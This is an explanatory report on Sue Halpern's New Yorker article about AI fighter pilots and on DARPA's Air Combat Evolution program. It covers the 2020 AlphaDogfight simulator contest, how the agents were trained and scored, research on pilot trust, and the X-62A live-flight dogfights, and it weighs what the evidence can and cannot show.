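# Sue Halpern's "The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots" and the evidence on AI air combat

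## The report and the program it covered

"The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots", a report by the American journalist Sue Halpern in the January 24, 2022, issue of *The New Yorker*, is about the effort to teach artificial intelligence to fly warplanes. Halpern has been a staff writer at the magazine and, according to Dartmouth's *Sue Halpern*, is a scholar-in-residence at Middlebury College who writes on science, technology and social issues. This account of the article is based on public descriptions of it, not on its text.

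*The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* covers AI technology for flying warplanes and features Tom Schnell, who directs the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, according to a short description on the university's news site (Iowa Now, 2022). Schnell's laboratory was a partner in Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the program in 2019 to build AI for air combat and measure pilots' trust in it.

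*AI enters the dogfight*, Strong and Green's February 2023 episode of the MIT Technology Review podcast *In Machines We Trust*, connects the article to the same program. Halpern was a guest, and the episode's source list includes her article and DARPA's video of the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated contest in which an AI beat an F-16 pilot 5-0 in August 2020. More recent flight tests prompted the episode. In late 2022, AI agents piloted an experimental fighter jet in a dozen tests, according to CNAS's *AI Enters the Dogfight* (2023).

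### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Specialists also call it within-visual-range combat, as opposed to beyond-visual-range combat, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. DARPA chose the dogfight even though it expected dogfights to be rare in the future, as it wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the statement that launched ACE.

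DARPA chose dogfighting mainly because of how air forces train people. Instructors teach new fighter pilots to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land. According to DARPA, they do this because dogfighting tests performance and builds trust, whether or not the pilot will ever need the skill in war. DARPA wanted the software to follow the same course, starting with basic maneuvers against a single opponent while fighter instructors watched. The scenarios would become harder and more realistic only after pilots had confidence in the software's behavior.

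Another reason was that dogfighting suits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A dogfight is highly nonlinear, so a small difference in position or timing can change its whole course, but it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what either aircraft can do. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that engineers could translate the fixed rules of a one-on-one fight into rewards, and that the simulator ran much faster than real time, so a program could fight many duels in quick succession. DeMay and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator for DARPA.

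Software already flew parts of many missions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one of the contest's teams, notes that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service follow deterministic rules, and attributes this to a general lack of trust in AI-based autonomy. A learned program, by contrast, has no rulebook that a pilot can read in advance, so confidence in it has to come largely from watching it perform. The dogfight was a hard, fast-moving task on which pilots already knew how to judge one another.

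The features that made the dogfight a good test problem also limit what success in it can show. A duel begins with one known enemy and ends with a winner. Before it starts, the pilot already knows much of what they would have to work out in war, such as who is hostile, how many aircraft are out there and whether to fight at all. DARPA treated the dogfight as an entry point partly for this reason, and people in the program kept describing it that way after the flying began. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that seeing the aircraft only as a dogfighting machine "misses the point"; the dogfight was the problem the team had to solve to start testing AI in the air.

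### Who does what in the cockpit

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between a person and an autonomous system that work together. DARPA's program page, *ACE*, describes a division of air combat in which the human handles the higher-level functions: setting the overall strategy of an engagement, choosing and ranking targets, and choosing the weapon. The autonomous system handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. The pilot becomes a mission commander who directs several uncrewed aircraft from a crewed one.

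In this scheme, software flies the pilot's own jet as well as the drones around it. The pilot would have to attend to a battle many miles wide while the jet made violent turns that he or she had not commanded, which probably explains why DARPA thought the idea's success would depend on trust.

DARPA calls the wider concept behind the program mosaic warfare. Instead of relying on a few very capable, expensive crewed aircraft, commanders would link crewed aircraft with much cheaper uncrewed ones, recombine them as needed and replace any they lost. One pilot cannot fly several aircraft by hand, so the concept depends on software that can manage the close fighting.

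A system with a human *in* the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human *on* the loop acts by itself as a person supervises and can intervene. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, calls operation under human supervision "supervised autonomy" and operation without it for some period "full autonomy."

ACE's design favors the second arrangement, at least for maneuver. DARPA said it wanted to automate the dogfight partly to allow reactions at machine speed, and a pilot who had to approve every turn would cancel that advantage. The human's role was less settled for targets and weapons. DARPA's page states only that a human "may" perform those functions. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a March 2021 presentation to a defense industry conference, Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE, listed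 where the human sits on the loop as "debatable."

On the same slide, Javorsek listed as *not* debatable that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. This prediction may well be right, but the evidence beside it, the 5-0 result, is not enough to establish it. The AlphaDogfight Trials matched an AI alone against a pilot alone in simulation, so they did not test how pilots perform with AI assistance.

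An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Software that flies the aircraft while a pilot chooses the target and authorizes the shot does not meet that definition, but nearly the same software would if its operators let it choose what to shoot at. Whether ACE's algorithms would become part of such a system in service therefore depended less on how well they flew than on what commanders, under rules on autonomous weapons, allowed them to do.

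Autonomous weapons also differ widely in scope. Most have narrow roles, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI. A system with full mission autonomy is given a broad goal by its operator, then develops and carries out its own plan of attack. The paper names air-to-air combat and the support of crewed aircraft as a central area of research on such systems. ACE, as DARPA described it, stopped well short of this, since the pilot remained in charge of the plan of attack. But its results were always likely to be used beyond the program. *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, a March 2021 news report in The War Zone, describes a DARPA plan to put the technology into drones that accompany crewed fighters, and adds that it could eventually help produce a fully autonomous combat aircraft.

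### What DARPA meant by trust

DARPA has publicly treated trust as the program's main goal, ahead of skill at dogfighting. When the agency announced its algorithm contracts in November 2020, Tim Grayson, who directed the office that ran ACE, said the program was ultimately about a protocol for "teaching humans to trust autonomy." DARPA (2020) also said the researchers would predict, measure, calibrate and increase trust.

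Calibrating pilots' trust means matching it to how reliable the system is, which can conflict with increasing it. Calibration raises trust when pilots underrate the software, but should lower it when they overrate it. In that second case, a program that aimed only to increase trust would do harm.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* uses the term "trust gap" for people's unwillingness to let a machine do a job even though it outperforms humans on benchmark tasks. The paper cites a study in which controllers who direct aircraft from the ground expected better work from pilots inside an aircraft, who had more "skin in the game," than from pilots flying by remote control, though no evidence showed a difference in performance. Other military personnel disputed the finding and said troops were learning to trust remotely piloted aircraft. In a fighter, a trust gap wastes the software and keeps the pilot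 busy with flying. The opposite error is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine too much, and it leaves the pilot looking elsewhere when the software makes a mistake.

SoarTech, a developer of military AI, was responsible for this in ACE, and its brief was more careful than Grayson's phrase. According to Halldale's *SoarTech Awarded Contract for Building and Calibrating Trust* (2020), SoarTech planned to estimate a pilot's trust from physiological data and the pilot's interactions with the system, compare that estimate with the dogfighting algorithms' abilities, and then adjust the pilot's trust to match them. SoarTech was also to build the interface through which the pilot would supervise the battle.

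Schnell's laboratory joined the program as one of SoarTech's partners. The University of Iowa (2026) reports that the laboratory has around 20 scientists, students and scholars, and more than a dozen aircraft in three hangars at the Iowa City airport. The aircraft include L-29 Delfins, Czechoslovak jet trainers designed in the 1950s, which the team can modify to imitate other aircraft such as the F-16. ACE used one of the L-29s for its early trust measurements. In September 2021, four months before Halpern's article, the laboratory hosted ACE's quarterly integration meeting in its hangar, according to the Operator Performance Laboratory's *Articles from September 2021* (2021).

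### The plan, from simulation to full-size jets

DARPA split the work into four technical areas and had contractors in all of them by November 2020.

| Technical area | Task | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dogfighting algorithms for single aircraft and teams | Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, physicsAI |
| 2 | Measuring and calibrating trust; the pilot's interface | SoarTech, with partners including the Iowa laboratory |
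| 3 | Testing how well the algorithms scale to large, mixed battles | Dynetics, Lockheed Martin |
| 4 | Full-size aircraft for experiments | Calspan |

The algorithms were to go through three phases: simulation, then small uncrewed aircraft, then full-size jets with a safety pilot on board. In each phase, the developers would move from one-on-one fights to two against one and two against two. DeMay and colleagues describe the earlier AlphaDogfight Trials as a way to reduce risk by finding out whether anyone could teach an algorithm to dogfight before DARPA committed to the larger program.

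The small aircraft were meant to address a known weakness of learned behavior. A program trained in a simulator can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist in real flight. The War Zone quotes Javorsek as saying that earlier efforts had been "brittle" in the move from simulation to real aircraft, because some solutions relied too heavily on digital artifacts. If a model aircraft crashes for this reason, the crash costs little and nobody is killed.

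For the last phase, DARPA hired Calspan, a company in Buffalo, New York, that has long built and flown research aircraft. On July 8, 2020, Calspan (2020) announced a four-year, $14.1 million contract. Its engineers would fit up to four L-39 Albatros jet trainers with its own fly-by-wire controls, in which electronic signals move the control surfaces, so that an AI program could fly the aircraft. The flights would take off from Niagara Falls International Airport and operate in a military operating area over Lake Ontario.

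The choice of aircraft remained uncertain. A DARPA spokesman told Host in September 2020 that the jets might be F-16s (*Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022*), and Javorsek's slides from March 2021 showed an F-16D beside the L-39. The dates also changed. The spokesman said live aircraft would fight one against one in January to March 2023, two against one that summer, and two against two in the last quarter of 2024, some months after a four-year contract announced in mid-2020 was due to end. By March 2021 the plan was for live dogfights in late 2023 and 2024.

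ACE was about halfway through its simulation phase at that point. In simulated fights in February 2021, two AI-controlled F-16s worked together against one enemy aircraft. The earlier contest had allowed only guns. The new fights added a longer-range missile and, with it, a rule that the software must not fire when a friendly aircraft is in the way, which matters a good deal once a person is flying nearby. DARPA planned the flights of small aircraft for late 2021, and Calspan had begun to modify the first L-39.

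When Halpern's article appeared in January 2022, ACE had a decisive win in a simulator, a growing number of simulated team fights, and a laboratory in Iowa studying how pilots reacted to AI decisions in the air. The program was still planning its full-size dogfights. At the end of that year, AI agents flew a full-size fighter for the program, using a modified F-16 rather than one of Calspan's L-39s.

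## The simulated contest of 2020

The AlphaDogfight Trials, the contest that produced the 5-0 result, ran from September 2019 to August 2020. DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from large defense contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The teams had less than a year to build their agents, or programs that choose actions.

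The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied everything except the agents, which the teams plugged into its simulator. Open-source software computed the flight of two F-16s, as DeMay and colleagues explain. The agents worked the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, so they had to learn to fly the aircraft before they could learn air combat. In Lockheed Martin's paper on its own entry, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) point out that many earlier projects had used simpler flight models or let the program choose from ready-made maneuvers.

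APL hosted the first two events in November 2019 and January 2020, and the teams' agents fought opponents that APL had written. The simplest opponent flew straight and level like a cruise missile. Others followed scripts, for example braking hard when an enemy closed from behind so that it would overshoot, and the best had taught themselves in simulation. Javorsek recalled in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many agents in the first trial flew into the ground or "would just forget about the bad guy altogether." By January, four months after the start, the leading agents' flying resembled the basic maneuvers that human pilots learn. The pandemic delayed the third and final event until August, and APL held an online scrimmage in the meantime in which the teams' agents fought one another.

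### How the agents learned

Lockheed's agent, which finished second, illustrates reinforcement learning well because its developers published the design in detail. At each step the agent received a list of numbers describing the two aircraft, set the controls, and got a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns the numbers into control settings. Lockheed's policies were neural networks, and training adjusted them to raise the expected total reward. Each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1 percent, so at 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counted about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

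The training method, soft actor-critic, uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate the reward they will bring. The first network gradually shifts toward the actions the second rates highly. The method also rewards the agent for varying its actions, which stops it from settling too early on the first tactic that works.

An untrained agent almost never wins, so it learns little from a reward for winning. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping, rewarding the agent for intermediate steps that experts consider useful. Its agents earned reward for getting behind the opponent with the nose pointed at it, closing the distance in a pursuit, and bringing the opponent within reach of the gun. They lost reward when the opponent did these things to them, and when they flew too low or overshot. Retired fighter pilots helped design some of these rewards.

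Lockheed trained three policies on different mixtures:

- The control-zone policy tried to reach a position behind the opponent from which escape is nearly impossible.
- The aggressive shooter earned more for close hits than for distant ones. It took shots from the side and head on, even when these exposed it to a counterattack.
- The conservative shooter earned the same for hits at any range, and learned to hold a scoring position even when each hit did little damage.

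Another network, the selector, chose 10 times a second which of the three policies should fly, and the chosen policy set the controls 50 times a second. Lockheed froze the three policies before training the selector, so that the selector's options would not change while it learned. Against any single opponent, the selector did at least as well as the best of the three policies, and across several opponents it did much better than any one of them.

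DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage behavior the designers did not intend, and that it limits what the agent can discover because the designers have already written in part of the solution. APL relied instead on a curriculum and self-play for its own best agents. The curriculum started with easier tasks and moved toward the full fight as the agent improved. In self-play, the newest version of an agent fought frozen copies of earlier versions. APL's system used Elo ratings, as in chess, to choose stronger copies more often. When the newest version won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the pool of opponents. The opponents therefore improved along with the learner, and their variety kept it from specializing against a single one.

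Heron's winning agent, Falco, had a different design from Lockheed's. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, told Janes that Heron used reinforcement learning end to end, from tactical decisions to control of the aircraft, while some rivals used hierarchies or expert rules. The first version stopped improving. Darcey told Overt Defense (*Exclusive Interview*, 2020) that Heron changed its learning algorithm around February or March 2020 and restarted training. Like AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, Falco trained in a league of competing agents. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that the league had 102 members and training took about five weeks.

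Reports that Falco trained on billions of dogfights probably mistake individual control decisions for whole fights. *AI Versus Ace*, a newsletter item from the time, equates 4 billion dogfights with roughly 12 years of experience, which would make each fight last a tenth of a second. Falco set its controls about 10 times a second, and at that rate 4 billion control decisions would take between 12 and 13 years.

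### The scoring rule and the head-on shot

An aircraft in the simulator damaged its opponent without firing bullets, whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree-wide cone extending from the aircraft's nose. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500. Each aircraft began with a health of 1 and lost when its health reached 0. It also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

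| Distance | Damage per second | Time to destroy a healthy target | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 1.0 | 1 second | about 17 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | about 35 feet |
| 2,000 feet | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | about 70 feet |
| 2,500 feet | 0.2 | 5 seconds | about 87 feet |

A close shot did far more damage than a distant one, provided the agent could keep the target inside a narrow cone. The quickest way to get a close shot was to fly straight at the opponent. Suppose two aircraft approach head on at a combined speed of *v* feet per second, and one aims perfectly from 3,000 feet down to 500. The pass lasts 2,500/*v* seconds and removes an average of 0.5 of the target's full health per second, for a total of 1,250/*v*. A single perfect pass therefore destroys the target at any combined speed below 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles per hour. At 1,000 miles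 per hour, it removes 85 percent of the target's health.

When a fight began from neutral positions, a head-on shot was available in the opening seconds. To attack from behind, a pilot first has to outturn the opponent, which takes time and may never work. Both aircraft could score on a head-on pass, so the more accurate one won. Heron told Aviation Week that it won many fights against Lockheed in the fractions of a second when the nose of Lockheed's aircraft drifted off target and Heron's stayed on.

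### The final and the match against the pilot

APL streamed the final online from August 18 to 20, 2020. The agents fought opponents supplied by APL on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day the top four met in a knockout, with 20 fights in each match. Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in one semifinal, and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2 in the other. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 to win the knockout.

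Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more hits than Heron's in the final, but from farther away, so they did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept coming. Under the scoring rule, an agent that ends a head-on pass at 800 feet gives up about 23 percent of the available damage. Pope and colleagues suspect they accidentally trained the agent to break off this way. During training they multiplied the aircraft's health by ten, which made fights longer and future position more valuable, and they gave no reward for finishing off a weakened opponent. In most fights Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange, but when it did, it usually gained the advantage.

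Heron's agent then fought "Banger," a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. They fought five times from neutral starts at different altitudes, with Banger flying in a virtual-reality headset. Heron won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft meet.

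"Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). He adapted and lasted longer each time. In the fifth fight, he maneuvered hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, survived the early passes and prolonged the fight, but still lost.

Colin Price, a Navy squadron commander who analyzed the match for The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun shots by the AI and none by Banger. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, gives the score as "15-0," which probably comes from Price's count.

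Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5-0. Pope and colleagues describe it as one of four agents to win such a match. These wins suggest that software had a large advantage over a pilot in this simulator even without Heron's particular design.

### What five wins can show

Much of that advantage came from information. At every step, the agents received the opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise. APL tried to give the pilot equivalent information through displays of range, closing speed and the opponent's direction, but he had to read them while flying. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. In a head-on shot at 1,000 feet, an error of 20 feet in the enemy's estimated position could be enough to cause a miss, since one degree of aim corresponds to about 17 feet. Price thought that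 supplying a real aircraft with good enough data was still some way off.

The simulated gun was also easier to aim than a real one. Pressman describes it as "essentially a laser beam," whereas a real pilot has to aim ahead of the target because bullets take time to arrive. Price estimated that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to judge range, lead and the target's plane of motion while avoiding a collision, and called it a low-probability shot for a human.

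Pilots also have little practice at the shot, because Navy training rules prohibit it and Air Force rules require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent. It notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at that range may fly into the debris. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues set out do not penalize that risk.

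Scharre, a defense analyst, replies that war isn't fair, and that an air force would welcome a tactic that is too precise for humans. This is a good answer to the complaint about training rules, which exist for safety in peacetime. It doesn't answer the complaints about debris and perfect information, because the agent would face those problems in combat too. Scharre also warns that agents trained in games often cope badly with small changes in the rules. Heron's tactic was well fitted to one damage formula, and the match didn't show how the agent would have done under another.

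In the headset, Banger couldn't feel the aircraft's motion, which pilots use as a cue. But he also escaped the physical strain of hard turns, which probably helped him. Price noted that the last fight included a long turn at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, which a pilot in a real jet can endure only by tensing the legs and abdomen and controlling each breath.

The fights were also a narrow sample of air combat, with one aircraft on each side and no missiles. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that fighting beyond visual range has gradually become the main type of air combat. POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter critical of Pentagon spending, dismissed the dogfight as a relic of the time before long-range radars and missiles. DARPA had never claimed otherwise, so this is a weak criticism of the contest but a fair warning against reading the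 score as a forecast of who would win an air battle.

Five fights is also a small sample. If the fights were independent, an agent with only a 55 percent chance of winning each one would still sweep all five about one time in twenty. They were not really independent, because Banger was learning, while the agent could not learn during the tournament under the contest rules. The count of 15 shots to none and Lockheed's separate sweep are both better evidence of a wide gap than the score. But nobody can tell from this match whether a pilot with 50 attempts would have found a defense.

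Lockheed's developers found that rounding differences of about one part in a million between processors could reverse the result of a fight. A dogfight magnifies small differences, so a tiny change in one control input can decide who gets the first good shot. Heron won far too consistently for the overall results to be random, but one fight between two well-matched agents is weak evidence of which is better, and a developer who reruns a fight on other hardware may see a different winner. In later versions of its agent, Lockheed cut off the trailing digits of the inputs and outputs. Errors in a real aircraft's sensors are much larger than one part in a million, so an agent trained only on exact numbers would need further testing before anyone relied on it in the air.

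### The organizers' case

DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three questions the contest was meant to settle. The first was whether anyone could teach an algorithm to dogfight. By August, most of the teams had agents that could fly a range of offensive, neutral and defensive maneuvers. This evidence is strong, because one clear demonstration is enough to show that something is possible, and several teams provided one. The paper's abstract goes further and states that AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts." That is true of this simulator and these matches, but the contest cannot show that it is true more broadly.

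The second question was whether DARPA could attract companies other than the usual defense contractors. Heron had just 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020), and PhysicsAI, another newcomer, reached the last four. The third was whether a competition could speed up development. The teams improved quickly without prize money, and Heron received Javorsek's old flight helmet. But DARPA ran no conventional contract for comparison, and APL was assessing an event that it had built and hosted, so the claim that the competition sped up development rests mostly on the organizers' judgment.

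Javorsek had the more modest aim of earning fighter pilots' respect, and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would count the event a success if it convinced just a couple of them. Price's reaction is some evidence that it did, since he listed the artificial conditions but still wrote that he was ready to invite AI into the cockpit.

DARPA officials differed in how much they claimed for the technology. In a speech opening the final, David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, said its tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers." Javorsek said the AI had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment," and estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16. Javorsek's caution fits the evidence better. He told Pressman that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," and Fortune (2024) reports that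 the first AI-controlled dogfight in a real aircraft did not take place until September 2023.

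## Tests in real aircraft, 2021 to 2026

In ACE's first flights with people on board, a human still moved the controls. By early 2021, test pilots were flying in one of the University of Iowa's two-seat L-29 trainers, as The War Zone reported at the time. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands so the AI appeared to be flying, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the test pilot's bodily responses, which let researchers study pilots' reactions well before anyone was ready to connect a machine-learning program to a jet's controls.

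### What the body reveals about trust

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment with nine pilots and nine combat scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission commander's task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers looked for signs of trust in three measures: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how the pilot's gaze moved between the task and the autonomy, and the pilot's mental workload. They checked these measures against conventional ratings of trust and concluded that they could measure potential indicators of trust during flight.

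They left for later work the question of whether each pilot trusted the software too much, too little or about the right amount. The signals alone are not enough to answer it. A pilot who stops checking on the aircraft may have learned that it flies well, or may be busy. Hard turns raise the heart rate even in a pilot who trusts the software completely. Workload also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Thompson (2022) examined how it varies with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the number of tasks in the cockpit, in a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*.

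SoarTech, the contractor responsible for trust in ACE, used a definition that shows what else a researcher needs to know. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, takes it from earlier research by Okamura and Yamada. It has three quantities:

- *P*(auto) is the probability that the software will succeed at a task.
- *P*(man) is the probability that the pilot will succeed at it by hand.
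- *P*(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of *P*(auto).

A pilot overtrusts the software when *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto), and undertrusts it when *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto). Suppose a pilot would win a certain type of fight 60 percent of the time. If the software would win 40 percent and the pilot believes it would win 80, the pilot will wrongly leave it in control. If the software would win 70 percent and the pilot believes it would win 90, the pilot overestimates the software, but this is not overtrust under the definition because leaving the software in control is the right decision.

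Gaze and heart rate can, at best, help estimate *P*(trust). The software's chance of success has to be estimated from other data, and it changes from moment to moment in a fight. SoarTech built a prototype display in a virtual-reality headset that showed the pilot an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this number was hard to compute and was useful only if reliable. Pilots found it useful to see whether the AI classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, though some wanted to see this only when it was defensive. The AI revised its assessments several times a second, so the developers had to slow the display down so that people could read it.

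In late January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School hosted a trust trial for ACE in simulators. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the trial was meant to gauge "pilot-agent alignment" but gives no results. Taylor defines trust as an attitude held in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability," and a pilot in a simulator is not physically vulnerable, which limits what a simulator trial can show about trust. The Iowa flights came closer to meeting that definition, although the pilots had a qualified human at the controls a few feet in front of them. DARPA planned to follow the trial with trust-calibration flights in a real fighter later in 2023.

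A more recent experiment, which ACE partly funded, tested a way of directing the pilot's attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat tasks during live maneuvers, with and without an attention aid. With the aid, the pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The abstract does not give the sizes of these effects. The researchers only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft, so the higher trust did not correspond to the reliability of any actual AI pilot. The result is good evidence that a display can change how much pilots trust a system, so it is important for the display to be accurate.

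### Javorsek's argument for counting takeovers

By September 2022 Javorsek, ACE's former manager, was directing the operational test team for the F-35 fighter. In a briefing that month, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), he proposed hours per disengagement, the average flying time between human takeovers, as a simpler measure than heart rate or gaze.

Javorsek took the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers tested with a person on the loop and recorded the miles between interventions. He argued that this record both verified the cars' performance and built trust in them, and that human supervision allowed developers to test over a great many miles. He counted roughly 20 years of work, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles on the way from partial to full automation. Air combat had "very few" flight hours and one aircraft, the X-62A, with two L-39s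 to come from ACE.

Javorsek cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to prove a self-driving vehicle at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate follows from a standard statistical rule that it takes about 3/*r* miles without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate per mile is below *r*. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the rule gives about 275 million miles. By the same rule, it would take about 3,000 flight hours without a takeover to show that an AI pilot needs one less than once in 1,000 hours.

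Javorsek's remedy was to put autonomy into whole squadrons of crewed fighters, starting with features that assist the pilot. One such feature, Death Claw, automated the last part of aiming the gun. The Test Pilot School flew it in 2017 in the aircraft that later became the X-62A. Javorsek reports that it improved performance substantially and that pilots' comments were all positive.

He was right that the Air Force had far too few flight hours, but his measure depends on the supervising pilot as well as the software, because a nervous pilot takes over from a good system too early and a complacent one leaves a bad system in control. The count therefore needs an independent check on whether each decision to take over or not was correct. The measure also works only if the hours are comparable. An hour of cruising is weak evidence about dogfighting, and hours flown with last month's software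 may not apply to this month's.

### AI at the controls of the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. For ACE, AI agents flew it several times over several days in early December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board.

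Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor as program manager, said DARPA saved a year or more by skipping the planned stage with small uncrewed aircraft. The X-62A's safety system made the shortcut reasonable. A safety pilot could disconnect the AI at any time, and an official quoted by AFRL said developers could update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness issues.

Hefron reported no major problems in the first flights but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA did not say what the differences were, although their size determines how much the simulated fights can show about real ones. In April 2024, Hefron told reporters that simulated and real tests still differed, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*.

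*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in what DARPA calls the first dogfights in the air between an AI and a human pilot. The AI began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second from meeting if that was their combined speed.

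The aircraft stayed much farther apart than those in the 2020 simulator. Under the 2020 scoring rule, a perfectly aimed head-on pass at 1,200 miles per hour would remove about 71 percent of the target's health if the attacker closed to 500 feet, but only about 11 percent if it broke off at 2,000 feet. Under that rule, at least, the tactic that beat Banger 5-0 would have done little damage at the distances flown over Edwards.

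#### The missing score

Officials declined to say how often the AI won, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won missed the nuance of the tests, which were meant to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat. That is a fair description of a first flight test, but the public still has no evidence that the AI fought better than the human in real aircraft.

The nearest thing to a published result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023 he said DARPA had briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the remark but does not make clear whether he meant the flights over Edwards or simulations. Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, saying that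 a person needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI a microsecond. He probably exaggerated the difference, since the agents in the 2020 contest updated their controls every 20 to 100 milliseconds and an aircraft also needs time to respond.

#### What the safety record covers

Test pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Aerospace America notes that each flight carried two pilots who could have taken over. The dogfight result is encouraging, but by Javorsek's standard it is very little data. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a takeover, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of needing one was below about 13 percent per flight. The developers also changed the software overnight and switched between versions of an agent in the air, so the flights did not repeat a single test. Such rapid revision is good for development but makes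 it hard to build up a long record for any one version.

The team also had to show that the agents obeyed rules. According to DefenseScoop, these included safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the aircraft's limits, and what the Pentagon called ethical requirements, such as following combat training rules and having a clear line of fire. A DARPA video states that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

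James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that ACE used "trust" to mean complying with these norms while achieving the objectives of the fight. The Iowa research used the word to mean the pilot's state of mind. A pilot can be uneasy with an agent that follows every rule, and Valpiani said that some of the agents' behavior had differed from what the team expected. The official accounts of the April 2024 dogfights covered safety and compliance but gave no measurements of the pilots' trust.

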